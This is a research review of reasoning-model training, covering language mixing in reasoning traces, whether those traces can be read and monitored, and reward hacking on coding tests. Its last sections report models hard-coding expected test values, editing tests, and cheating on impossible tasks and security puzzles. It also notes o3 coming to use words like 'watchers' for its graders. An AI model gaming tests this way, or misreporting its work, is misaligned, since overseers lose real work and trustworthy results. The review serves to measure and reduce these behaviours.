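In their main experiment, Li and colleagues blocked every English token while QwQ-32B-Preview answered Chinese questions. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 5.6 percentage points, or 28 of the 500 problems (p = 0.0017). But the model did better when it could write only Chinese on 118 fill-in-the-blank questions from the Gaokao, the Chinese university entrance exam. They attribute this to the model's training data, where such questions would appear mostly in Chinese.

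They acknowledge that blocking tokens might itself lower accuracy, since it forces the model to use wording it wouldn't otherwise choose. The Gaokao result shows that blocking doesn't always lower accuracy. Memorization is another possible explanation for the MATH-500 loss. Tu and colleagues found signs that a related Qwen model had seen many MATH-500 problems, which were originally written in English, during training. If QwQ-32B-Preview partly remembers the English solutions, blocking English would keep it from using them. That would also fit the Gaokao result, where the remembered material would be in Chinese.

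The second experiment tried to identify which language switches help. Li and colleagues generated solutions with and without a switch at a given point and compared the answers. Across the 2,670 points tested in the Gaokao data, the switch made a wrong answer right in 14% of cases, made a right answer wrong in 10%, and made no difference in 76%. They trained a small network, called a probe, to predict these effects from the model's internal activations, and used it to block or force switches as the model wrote. Accuracy rose by 1.62 points on MATH-500 and by 2.92 points on the Gaokao questions.

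These gains are small for the size of the tests. Each Gaokao test set had about 24 problems, so one problem changes the score by about four points, and the average gain over five random splits was less than one problem. A probe trained on Gaokao questions raised MATH-500 accuracy by 3 points, which is somewhat better evidence that some switches are predictably useful. But if three-quarters of switches have no effect on the answer, "strategy" describes only a minority of them.

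Much of the apparent benefit of language mixing may come from reasoning in a stronger language rather than from switching between languages. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that when Swahili or Telugu traces were translated into English and given back to the model, accuracy was usually higher than with the original traces. The content was the same, so the models were better at using it in English. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports a similar effect for scripts. When the question was in neither Latin nor Chinese script, restricting the reasoning to one of those two improved performance.

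Lin and Jurgens's study, the largest on this question, covers 80,532 responses from three models and 120 fine-tuned versions of them, in seven languages including Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba. They estimated how features of a trace relate to the chance of a correct answer, adjusting for differences between models, languages and questions. Traces mainly in English were more likely to end in a correct answer than traces mainly in the prompt's language. The effect was 0.43 in log-odds, which would raise a 50% chance of success to about 61%.

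Among mixed traces, accurate word choice and a more even balance of languages were associated with correct answers, while frequent switching was associated with wrong ones. The link between frequent switching and wrong answers is less certain, because an earlier sample of about 7,000 traces from 15 models showed no significant effect. These associations also don't establish causation. A model may switch often because it is already failing, as Li and colleagues saw when QwQ-32B-Preview changed language on problems it couldn't solve.

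There is strong evidence that models often reason better in English, but only weak evidence that alternating between languages helps. The even-balance result is the main exception, since it favours substantial mixing over a trace that is nearly all English.

### What staying in the user's language costs

If English works better, a model that reasons in the user's language should lose some accuracy. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, using six released reasoning models and 11 languages. Asking a model to reason in a particular language often failed. A 32-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 used the requested language on only 46% of AIME problems, and when told to reason in French, it nearly always reasoned in English. When they started each trace with a sentence in the requested language, the share of traces in that language rose to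 98%, but accuracy fell from 26% to 17%.

The effect on accuracy depended on difficulty. When it reasoned in the user's language, the same model fell from 40% to 33% accuracy on graduate-level science questions but improved slightly on school arithmetic, from 70.2% to 71.7%. Smaller models lost accuracy on arithmetic too.

Forcing a finished model to reason in a particular language probably overstates how much performance is lost by using that language, because the model has had little practice reasoning in it. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters with reinforcement learning in 11 languages. Some runs gave a bonus for reasoning in the prompt's language, and others for reasoning in English. Reasoning in English scored only 1.3 to 4.1 points higher on average, depending on the model. The gap was wider for Bengali,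 Telugu and Swahili than for French, German, Chinese or Japanese, and for one small model it reached 10 points or more on easy mathematics in some languages.

These averages leave out the hardest cases. Dobler and colleagues gave the bonus for the prompt's language only where the starting model already used that language in at least 2.5% of its traces, because a reward can't reinforce something that never happens. For most of the already post-trained Qwen3 models, only Chinese qualified. Since every run had some language bonus, the gap measures the loss from reasoning in the user's language instead of English, not the loss from adding a language term to an outcome-only reward.

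### How much a language reward deters

How well a language reward works depends on its size and on what it measures. Under DeepSeek's reward, leaving the format term aside, the expected reward for a trace is

expected reward = p + (1 − f)

where p is the chance of a correct answer and f is the share of foreign words. A trace with 10% foreign words loses 0.1, so mixing still pays if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 0.1. A trace entirely in the wrong language loses 1, as much as a wrong answer costs, so a complete switch practically never pays.

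In Li and colleagues' tests, QwQ-32B-Preview wrote 4.28% of its tokens outside Chinese, which would lower its score under DeepSeek's reward by about 0.043. Blocking English lowered its accuracy by 0.056. If that drop reflects the true benefit of mixing, this rough comparison suggests the model would still earn slightly more total reward by mixing languages.

GRPO makes the deterrent much stronger on easy problems. Suppose all eight rollouts for a prompt are correct, four with no foreign words and four with 10%. The rewards are 2 and 1.9, with a mean of 1.95 and a standard deviation of 0.05. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as for right and wrong answers in an evenly split group. The threshold of 0.1 therefore matters only where rollouts differ in correctness. On problems that the model always solves, GRPO penalizes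 even slight mixing at full strength, without reducing accuracy on those problems.

Mistral's reward instead gives 0.1 for the right format, 0.9 for a correct answer, and another 0.1 if a classifier finds that the problem, reasoning and answer are all in the same language. A few foreign words probably don't lose the language bonus, because the classifier would still recognise the main language. Switching completely to English loses only 0.1, so it increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 0.1/0.9, or about 11 percentage points. Mistral also normalises advantages over a larger batch rather than within each group, so GRPO doesn't magnify this small bonus in the same way.

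Even so, the bonus seems to have been enough. *Magistral* reports that early runs without any language constraint often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. For the final training, Mistral added the bonus, translated 10% of the English problems into six other languages and instructed the model to use the user's language. The resulting model kept to that language with little mixing. It scored 73.6% on AIME 2024 in English and between 63.7% (Chinese) and 69.3% (Spanish) in the other six languages. All these gaps are smaller than 11 points, so if they are a fair guide to how much English would help, switching to it would have lost the model more reward than it gained. Mistral saw roughly similar gaps in the model it started from, so they don't measure how much accuracy the bonus took away.

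Dobler and colleagues give their language bonus only when the answer is correct. A correct answer earns 1, with 0.5 more for format and 0.5 more for language. If the format is right and the language bonus is all or nothing, a correct answer earns 2 in the rewarded language and 1.5 in any other, so switching languages increases the expected reward only if it makes a correct answer over a third more likely. A model that solves 60% of problems in Thai would have to solve more than 80% in English to benefit from switching, while one that solves 15% in Swahili would need just over 20%. The bonus therefore deters switching least in the languages where English tends to help most.

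| Reward | Correct answer | Largest language bonus | Full switch to English pays if |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 1 | 1, in proportion to words | practically never |
| *Magistral* | 0.9 | 0.1, all or nothing | accuracy rises by over 11 points |
| Dobler and colleagues | 1 | 0.5, only if correct | accuracy rises by over a third of its level |

The condition on correctness also prevents a model from earning the language reward for wrong answers. DeepSeek's formula gives a wrong answer in perfect Chinese the full language reward, so a model that solves few problems can earn most of its reward from language alone. In early experiments with less common languages, Dobler and colleagues had seen training collapse or the model fit itself to the format reward. Their conditional reward avoided this, and 94.9% of responses kept to the training language.

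### Repairs without a language reward

Fine-tuning on a few examples takes less compute than another round of reinforcement learning. Qi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 model on 100 translated solutions per language. The share of traces in the user's language rose to nearly 100% for Thai and Telugu and to about 80% for Japanese, but accuracy fell. Increasing the number of examples to 250 recovered very little of the lost accuracy. This is a quick way to get readable traces from a finished model if the user can accept more wrong answers.

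Another option is to improve the mixing instead of removing it. Lin and Jurgens compared six kinds of fine-tuning and found that practice at translating ordinary sentences into English, without any reasoning examples, changed the mixing most. The models chose words more accurately and switched less often, and their accuracy on reasoning tasks in low-resource languages (those with little training text) rose by 1.7 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.1). Training on example traces, whether in English, the user's language or a mixture, changed the mixing very little. The translation method suits a developer who wants better answers in Yoruba or Amharic, but it doesn't give users a trace they can read, because it makes the model more likely to reason in a different language from the question.

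Even when models are rewarded for reasoning in the language of the question, the languages of the training problems affect which language they use. Dobler and colleagues trained models in one language, with a bonus for reasoning in it, and then tested them in languages they hadn't trained on. The models used the training language in 51% of responses and the language of the question in only 35%. When trained on all 11 languages together, the models matched the language of the question even in languages outside the 11. Mistral saw the same effect with far less data. Translating a tenth of its problems into six languages was enough for its model to reason in other languages too.

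Trainers should check any repair with a different measure from the one used in the reward. A model can raise its share of target-language words by padding the trace, since 50 foreign words are 10% of a 500-word trace but only 5% of a 1,000-word one. A classifier that gives one label per trace can miss dozens of scattered foreign words. Counting the language switches in each trace and the foreign words per 1,000 words, on problems as hard as those the model will face in use, would reveal both problems.

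## Reasoning traces that are hard to read

A trace can stay in one language and still be hard to follow. In the mildest cases, it runs to thousands of words without a break, repeats itself, and switches approaches without warning. Each sentence makes sense, but finding the step that matters takes a long time.

Other traces are hard to read because the model leaves out verbs, makes up abbreviations or uses ordinary words in unusual senses. Sullivan and Koller give an example of the style that users complain about in Anthropic's Claude models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land," which means that only owners can merge.

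The most serious complaint is that some passages look like nonsense. In published traces from OpenAI's o3, words such as "vantage", "illusions" and "disclaim" recur with no clear connection to the problem, sometimes more than ten times in one passage.

A trainer needs to know which complaint applies, because better paragraphing does nothing for a passage that has no meaning.

### How to score readability

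If people will have to read the traces, the most direct test is to have people read them. This is slow, and the result depends on the reader, since a chemist can follow a trace that a programmer can't. People can also understand a trace without learning how the model reached its answer, because the wording of a step only partly shows whether the step mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) sampled many continuations to measure how much each step of a trace changed the chance of a correct answer. They then trained a model to predict a step's importance from its text. Training improved its predictions a lot on traces that ended in wrong answers, but on correct ones they stayed far from the best possible score.

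Asking a language model to grade the traces is much cheaper. But *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tested three leading models as judges and found that they gave incomplete reasoning higher marks for completeness than it deserved. Which model did best depended on the task, and all three were much better at noticing that a trace contained an error than at locating it. A judge may also mark a trace down for being technical rather than for being badly written.

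A third method tests whether a weaker model can use the trace. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, cut each trace off at successive points and had a small model continue from each one. Their main score, transfer utility, is the small model's average accuracy across the cuts. Sullivan and Koller also cut traces short, but they hid the question and asked small models to guess which answer the original model would give. Hiding the question prevents the small models from solving the problem themselves, but it favours traces that restate the question.

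Both versions can give a high score to a trace that states the answer early and explains nothing. Roytburg and colleagues checked for this by using only the part of each trace before the correct answer first appeared. The ranking of models changed little (average correlation 0.84). They didn't test human readers, and a small model may be able to use text that baffles a person, or fail to use text that a person finds clear.

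### Jose's study of illegible traces

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) is the best-known study of apparent nonsense in reasoning traces. It covers 14 models and reports that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their traces, then wrote coherent answers. Claude models' traces were more readable. Within a family trained the same way, larger models tended to have less readable traces, and harder questions made traces less readable.

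Jose tested R1 on the first 100 questions of GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with the multiple-choice options removed. R1 answered each question three times, and GPT-4o graded the traces for illegibility, with higher scores meaning harder to read. R1 averaged 4.30.

Jose also cut off traces at the point where their legibility fell below a threshold and had the models answer from what was left. Accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the unreadable text helped the models answer correctly. But cutting a trace also makes it shorter and removes any good reasoning after the cut. Isolating the effect of the unreadable text would require removing the same amount of readable text from similar traces and comparing the losses in accuracy.

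### The re-run with another provider

Jose ran R1 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies hosting the model. The writer nostalgebraist suspected that Targon, the company that handled Jose's requests, had set R1 up badly. Nostalgebraist's *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* used the same code and questions but sent them to a different company, Novita.

| | Targon (original) | Novita (re-run) |
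|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The figures for Targon come from nostalgebraist's analysis of Jose's published data. The paper reported a higher share of traces scoring 7 or more, 29.4%. In the re-run, no trace scored above 5, and only three scored 5. GPT-4o's comments on those three mention convoluted explanations, repetition and chemical notation that might confuse a reader who doesn't know it. Those scores are debatable, but none of the traces was gibberish.

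Both companies seem to have stored the model's weights at the same reduced precision, so precision probably doesn't explain the difference. Novita's answers were better, which suggests it wasn't running a damaged copy of R1. DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service, so nobody can compare either company's copy with an official version.

One of nostalgebraist's comparisons is weaker than it looks. On the questions where Targon's traces averaged 7 or more, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. But these questions were selected because Targon's traces were bad, and bad traces tend to end in wrong answers. Even two identical servers would show some gap on questions selected this way. The overall error rates, 40.3% for Targon and 28.8% for Novita, don't have this problem.

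Jose replied that the evidence was "pretty convincing" and that, because faulty hosting had contaminated the results, the paper did not support some of its claims. Jose had chosen providers by OpenRouter's labels and said it would have been better to test each provider's accuracy first. Jose also mentioned a smaller problem raised in other feedback, that the grader gave bad scores to some traces that were readable but hard to follow.

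Jose conceded some points but maintained that unreadable reasoning could still help a model more than no reasoning, even if readable reasoning would help it more. In another of the paper's experiments, with 100 samples for each of 100 questions, readable traces were not consistently more accurate than unreadable ones. Jose also thought the results for Qwen models such as QwQ might depend less on the provider, but wasn't confident.

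*What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) describes similar trouble reproducing the behavior in open models, as well as problems with using AI judges to detect it. Different judges gave inconsistent scores and may have penalised Chinese words that made sense in context. When QwQ was given traces to work from, those with worse scores led to more correct answers, but the effect disappeared after controlling for length. Longer traces may have contained both more useful reasoning and more text for the judge to mark down.

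As a result, there is no longer good evidence that a correctly hosted R1 writes nonsense. R1-Zero is a separate case, because DeepSeek's researchers found its traces hard to read and retrained the model partly for that reason. Jose's score for R1-Zero was 4.59, barely worse than R1's 4.30, which would be a surprisingly small improvement from that retraining. A fault in the hosting of R1 would explain the small difference. The wider claims about larger models and harder questions need to be tested again with providers whose hosting has been checked. Pape and colleagues found that identical weights behave differently in different programs, which suggests that such checks should be routine.

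### Do stronger models write less usable traces?

Roytburg and colleagues ran a much larger study, collecting 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from law school admission tests. Two small models, Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B, continued the traces. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers used only problems that all the large models had answered correctly.

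They conclude that the highest-performing and the most concise models rank lowest for transfer utility. Their ranking gives a more mixed picture.

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for transfer utility | Rank for brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 10 | 6 |
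| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 6 | 7 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 5 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 8 | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 1 |

The most accurate model ranks second from last, but two of the four most accurate rank first and third. Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility. The overall ranks in this table give only about −0.17, which could easily arise by chance with 12 models. Without OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models, the correlation is about 0.27. The study is therefore better evidence about GPT-OSS than about strong models in general.

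Transfer utility is more clearly linked to length, with longer traces tending to score higher (a correlation of 0.68). OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716 tokens per trace, roughly 4,000 words, while Gemma-3-12B averaged only 686 tokens. Spelling out every step helps a small model but gives a person more to read, so a trainer has to decide whether the traces are for small models or for people.

Transfer utility also helped predict how well a small model could check a trace for errors. On mathematics, when the researchers inserted an error into each trace, the small models wrongly flagged fewer correct traces from models with higher transfer utility. The correlation between transfer utility and the small models' precision was 0.90, or 0.84 after controlling for length. On science questions, the correlation disappeared after controlling for length, probably because the small models lacked the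 scientific knowledge to check the facts.

The monitor scored 0.83 out of 1 at finding errors inserted into GPT-OSS-120B's mathematics traces, but only 0.47 at finding errors the model had made itself. For R1, the score fell only from 0.90 to 0.85. Part of GPT-OSS-120B's drop may be due to the choice of problems, since the natural errors came from problems that most of the models got wrong, and a very accurate model's remaining mistakes may be especially hard to spot.

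Roytburg and colleagues also tested whether existing reward models, networks trained to score the quality of responses, give higher scores to traces with high transfer utility. Two of the reward models they tried score whole responses, and one scores individual steps. Across 1,761 problems that all 12 models had solved, the correlations between a trace's score and its transfer utility ranged from −0.09 to 0.02. Adding one of these reward models to the training would therefore probably not make traces more usable, unless developers first trained it to reward usability.

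### Did the reward make traces harder to follow?

Sullivan and Koller trained the same base models both with reinforcement learning and by imitation, so their experiment gives better evidence than released models do about whether rewarding correct answers made reasoning traces harder to read. For Llama and Gemma, the reinforcement learning traces were harder for outside models to follow, even when the two versions were about equally accurate. For Qwen, there was almost no difference.

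They suggest that wording drifts when a model has to learn something new. Before training, Qwen could already answer about 61% of the problems, counting answers the grading had missed, while Llama could answer 8% and Gemma 3%. The explanation is plausible, but only one model already had the skill, so something else about Qwen could explain the difference. Training one model on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of problem would be a better test.

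Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting language drift limits the reward a model can earn, and conclude that making traces easier to monitor must reduce performance on the hardest tasks. The theorem doesn't support that conclusion, because their measure of drift covers answers as well as reasoning. It is the KL divergence between everything people would write and everything the model writes.

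Suppose that people get a problem right 60% of the time and a model gets it right 99% of the time. When the model is right, its traces are exactly like those of people who are right, and the same holds when it is wrong. Every trace is then as readable as a person's. The drift is nevertheless

0.6 · ln(0.6 / 0.99) + 0.4 · ln(0.4 / 0.01) ≈ 1.18

If accuracy rises to 99.9%, the drift rises to about 2.09, and it grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%. By this definition, a model drifts just by making fewer mistakes than people do.

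Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers. They argue that on problems people can't solve, correct answers after human-like traces would mean the words had changed meaning. But a model could write a correct and readable solution that people rarely find. The theorem does not establish whether keeping traces readable reduces accuracy, and Sullivan and Koller report no experiment that tests this.

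### Why o3 repeats odd words

*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) lists six possible causes of strange wording and suggests a way to test each. The main dispute about o3 is whether its odd words are uncorrected drift, a shorthand that helps the model, or an effect of training after the reinforcement learning.

The best evidence that word meanings drift comes from OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), which follows o3 through part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The model used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more and more often, and increasingly to mean whoever or whatever might be checking or grading its work. The change was hard to notice because the words are ordinary, and the researchers found it only by reading many traces themselves. The paper does not show whether the new meanings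 helped o3 earn reward.

Odd words could also spread just because they happen to appear alongside good reasoning, as the covariance rule predicts. Meta's report on CWM, an open coding model, describes something similar in a passage quoted in the comments on 1a3orn's post. Gibberish usually earned lower rewards and declined early in training, but it could increase later if some rollouts containing it succeeded.

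The case for useful shorthand is strongest for words with a consistent meaning, such as "watchers", a compact name for a concept that o3 often needed. The benefit of writing "illusions" ten times is much less clear. 1a3orn suggests that such passages might help a model break out of a line of thought that isn't working, by separating the old attempt from a new one. In one published trace, o3 repeats several words many times, writes that it is going insane, and then steps back and decides what to do. That fits the suggestion, but a single trace can't show that the repetition helped.

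A small informal test suggests that some of the words mean little to o3. When a user put "disclaim" and "marinade" into a prompt, o3 ignored them, but it commented on other random words. Words may work differently in a prompt than in the model's own reasoning, so this is only weak evidence.

Shorthand that looks efficient may not save tokens. On logic puzzles, DeepSeek-V3.2, which was trained with a length penalty, shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs". Each abbreviation takes two tokens, while the full word takes one. A longer passage took 92 tokens in shorthand and 89 in full words. The model seems to have been imitating how people write quick notes rather than inventing a more compact language.

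The third explanation is that o3's safety training, which included supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces, caused most of the heavy repetition. One of the OpenAI post's authors has since argued this after reading examples, because traces from before safety training contain much less repetition. If so, the most famous examples of nonsense come largely from imitation training, not from rewarding correct answers. Measuring the repetition rate at checkpoints before and after safety training would test this.

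1a3orn uses word counts to argue against the suspicion that o3 was deliberately hiding its reasoning. If unusual words such as "marinade" were a disguise, they should be more common when the model has something to hide. But "marinade" was 8,344 times as common as in ordinary text when o3 was answering science questions, and 6,943 times as common in tests of its alignment.

Drift during reinforcement learning probably explains the changed meanings, and later training may explain much of the repetition. Neither effect seems inevitable. In nostalgebraist's experience, R1's traces on GPQA are long but fluent, while o3's turn into strings of odd words on the same questions. The comparison is imperfect, though, because DeepSeek had trained R1 to be readable.

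OpenAI could test whether the words are useful by removing them from o3's traces and letting the model continue. If they are, accuracy should fall considerably more than when the same number of ordinary filler words are removed. Outsiders can't easily run this test because OpenAI generally gives users summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the full text.

### Repairing readability with better examples

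DeepSeek repaired this mainly by changing the examples the model learned from. Before the reinforcement learning for R1, it fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand traces written in a conversational style with short paragraphs. Later it sampled many solutions from a partly trained model and kept the correct ones, except those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks. It used the remaining reasoning examples, about 600,000, in another round of supervised fine-tuning.

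This approach is simple, doesn't require a learned judge, and avoids rewarding the model for a trace's content, which has its own dangers. But these filters check only layout and language. A trace in tidy English paragraphs passes even if it skips the most important step or uses a word with a private meaning. The filters also discard some good traces, particularly on programming problems, where a code block may be the clearest way to explain an idea.

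DeepSeek didn't report how much the filters improved readability on their own. R1's good score in the re-run suggests that the whole recipe worked, but confirming this would require a score for R1-Zero from an equally reliable host. R1 also went through more reinforcement learning after the fine-tuning, which could undo the new style. Anyone who copies the method can check for this by scoring traces before and after that stage.

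Newer proposals include usability in the reward, as Yu and colleagues did with their sufficiency score. Roytburg and colleagues suggest rewarding transfer utility, but they haven't trained a model that way. Since longer traces tend to score higher, a model might learn to write longer traces instead of better ones. A trainer could limit this by comparing traces of similar length and scoring only the text before the answer first appears.

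Current models still have these problems. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a passage of broken fragments that the evaluation group METR found in GPT-5's reasoning while testing the model. OpenAI's later GPT-5.3-Codex wrote 0.55% of its reasoning tokens in non-Latin script, up from 0.016% for GPT-5, and did so more often in traces that were stuck in loops. Users have built tools that translate Claude's jargon into plain English. Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning, and readability measures can't detect steps missing from the trace.

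## Code that passes the tests without doing the task

A coding model usually earns its reward only if its program passes every test in a suite. Each test runs the program on one input and compares the output with an expected one. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) notes that this reward is reliable only if the suite is complete and the expected outputs can be trusted. Real suites are never complete. For example, a function that takes two 32-bit integers has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, and a suite might include twenty of them.

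Suppose a program is wrong on a share e of all inputs, and a suite tests m inputs drawn at random. The program passes every test with probability (1 − e)^m. If it is wrong on 5% of inputs, it passes all 20 tests in a suite 36% of the time. Catching it 95% of the time takes 59 tests, and catching a program that is wrong on 1% of inputs equally often takes 299. Good testers do better by choosing inputs where programs tend to fail, but they still miss the cases they didn't think of.

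Training can teach a model to exploit these gaps because GRPO reinforces a passing program the same way whether or not it does the task. Suppose that on a set of hard problems, genuine attempts pass 10% of the time and programs written around the tests pass 90% of the time. Suppose also that the model starts by writing around the tests in 2% of rollouts. If each round of training reproduces the mix among the passing rollouts, and genuine attempts don't improve, the odds of writing around the tests rise ninefold per round, and the share goes from 2% to 16%, 62% and then 94%. On easy problems, where genuine attempts also pass 90% of the time, the share stays at 2%.

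A test with a wrong expected output is worse than a missing test. Every correct program fails it, so only rollouts that get around it earn a reward.

### Bugs, special cases and tampering

Test overfitting covers several behaviors that need different repairs. For example, a model writing a function that returns the number of days in a month might forget leap years and still pass because no test includes one. This is an ordinary bug, and people often write such code without looking at the tests.

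A model that can see or guess the tests might instead recognise the tested months and return the expected numbers only for those. Developers call this special-casing or hard-coding. If the model can also change the grading files or software, it might leave the function broken and make the test accept any answer. Such tampering and special-casing are both forms of reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way its designers didn't intend.

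### The hidden-test gap

The basic check is to grade programs on both the visible tests and hidden tests, which the model never saw in its prompt or through feedback, and report the difference in pass rates. Suppose a trainer gives a model 500 problems and takes one program for each. A program counts as passing only if it passes every test in a set, and every program that passes the hidden tests also passes the visible ones. The model passes the visible tests on 450 problems (90%) and the hidden tests on 360 (72%), a gap of 18 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval of about 15 to 21. A reward based on the visible tests would have reinforced all 450 programs, including the one in five that fail the hidden tests.

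Ordinary bugs can also cause a gap between the pass rates on visible and hidden tests, so the gap alone doesn't show that the model aimed at the tests. If every program has bugs that affect 1% of inputs, and each problem has three visible tests and 40 hidden ones, the programs will pass all the visible tests about 97% of the time and all the hidden ones about 67% of the time. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which shows models up to three tests per problem, therefore doesn't count a program as reward hacking just because it passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones. A monitor also has to find values copied from the tests, or a trivial program that returns fixed answers.

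The gap between visible and hidden test results is easier to interpret if both sets of tests are drawn at random from one pool, in equal numbers. Some gap will remain if the model can run the visible tests, because honest debugging fixes the bugs those tests reveal and leaves the others. A trainer also needs the starting checkpoint's gap for comparison, and should read some of the programs that passed only the visible tests. Reading programs that passed both sets can catch special-casing that the gap misses, since a program with a special case for one faulty visible test can be correct everywhere else and pass every hidden test.

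*hacktrace* (2026) lists ten training runs that differed only in their random seed. In seven of them, the final model passed the visible tests on 90% to 100% of problems but passed the full set of tests on only 1.7%. Two other runs collapsed, and their models passed no tests.

### What Anthropic found in Claude

Anthropic reported special-casing in the 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a document on the model's testing and safety. When editing files and running tests by itself as an agent, the model sometimes wrote code that returned the expected test values directly, or changed the tests to match its output. It usually did this after several general solutions had failed, particularly when the tests conflicted. It often noted the special case in a code comment.

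Anthropic attributes the behavior to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. The card describes no experiment that isolates the effect of the reward, but Anthropic could read the training transcripts, and the tendency to special-case tests after repeated failure is what one would expect from a reward for passing them. User testing missed the behavior because it was rare in normal use. Automated classifiers found it in the training transcripts, and Anthropic partially fixed it before release.

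For the next models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, Anthropic improved its monitoring, trained human reviewers to spot reward hacks, made its training environments harder to exploit and adjusted the reward. It also made the instructions in those environments more consistent with what the reward paid for. Otherwise, a model that is told to write a general solution and then earns a reward for a special case is learning to ignore the instruction. The system card for the two models gives these rates of reward hacking:

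| Measure | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack-prone tasks, by classifier | 44% | 4% | 9% |
| Hack-prone tasks, by hidden tests | 23% | 12% | 13% |
| Impossible tasks, plain request | 78% | 51% | 51% |
| Impossible tasks, told not to hard-code | 80% | 7% | 19% |
| Training environment 1, by classifier | 54% | 13% | 15% |
| Training environment 2, by classifier | 4% | 2% | 2% |

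Anthropic reports average decreases of 69% for Sonnet 4 and 67% for Opus 4, but averaging the relative decreases in the six rows gives about 65% and 59%. Anthropic later corrected some of the results, raising one of Opus 4's rates from 5% to 19%, and may not have recalculated the reported averages.

The fall from 44% to 4% probably overstates the improvement. Anthropic chose those tasks because Sonnet 3.7 tended to game them, so most other models would look better on them. It also used its classifiers to monitor training, and the new models may partly have learned to avoid what the classifiers recognise. The hidden tests, which don't depend on a classifier, show the rate on the same tasks falling by only about half. Since Anthropic made all its changes together, the table can't show which helped.

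Each impossible task contained a fault that Anthropic didn't mention to the model, such as a bug in a test. In one, the model had to write a function that computes integrals, but one of the four tests expected a wrong value. Sonnet 3.7 wrote a correct solution and then hard-coded the answers to all four tests. When the user asked it not to hard-code anything and to report faulty tests, it still special-cased the faulty test. Opus 4 also special-cased that test when it wasn't given those instructions, though it noted that the expected value seemed wrong. When it was given them, it left its correct function unchanged and reported the fault.

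### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models coding problems whose tests contradict the written task. The problems came from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source projects. An AI model created the contradictions by changing one expected output or by adding a test that requires a different output for the same input. The models under test were told to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. A program can pass these tests only by violating the task, so the pass rate measures how often the models cheat.

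Zhong and colleagues checked the altered SWE-bench tests and kept the 349 tasks where both the project's real fix and the unrepaired code failed them. They couldn't run a similar check on the 103 LiveCodeBench problems because they had no standard solutions for them.

OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected test output had been altered, and on 54% of those with contradictory tests. It cheated on only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems with one altered output. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 also used special cases and more elaborate tricks, such as changing how the program compares values.

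Models cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easier. Every altered task is impossible, however easy the original was, so this result is consistent with models special-casing the tests after failing to solve the task. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a model needs to understand the code before it can cheat, which takes longer on a hard task.

A pass proves that the program violates the written task, but it doesn't show why. In real projects, a test is sometimes more up to date than the description, and Claude Opus 4.1 justified one violation by saying it kept the software compatible with older versions. The rates also don't estimate how often models cheat in ordinary work, where most tasks can be solved without cheating.

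### Audits of solutions that passed

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) shows how much a public test suite can miss. In one experiment, models repeatedly revised their code to satisfy a program that checks code quality, with the public tests as a safeguard. The share of correct solutions on HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, still fell by up to 9.94 percentage points compared with a single attempt. Results did not clearly change on contest problems published after the models' training data ended, so part of the loss may be specific to HumanEval+. The models had probably seen its problems in training, and revising a remembered solution can break it.

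In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited solutions to 23 security puzzles that a model passes by submitting a secret string. This checks even less than a test suite does, because it ignores how the model got the string. An AI judge and a pattern-matching program reviewed 1,518 transcripts from 22 models, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. With a neutral prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the puzzles on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. An earlier audit had put that share at 3.4%.

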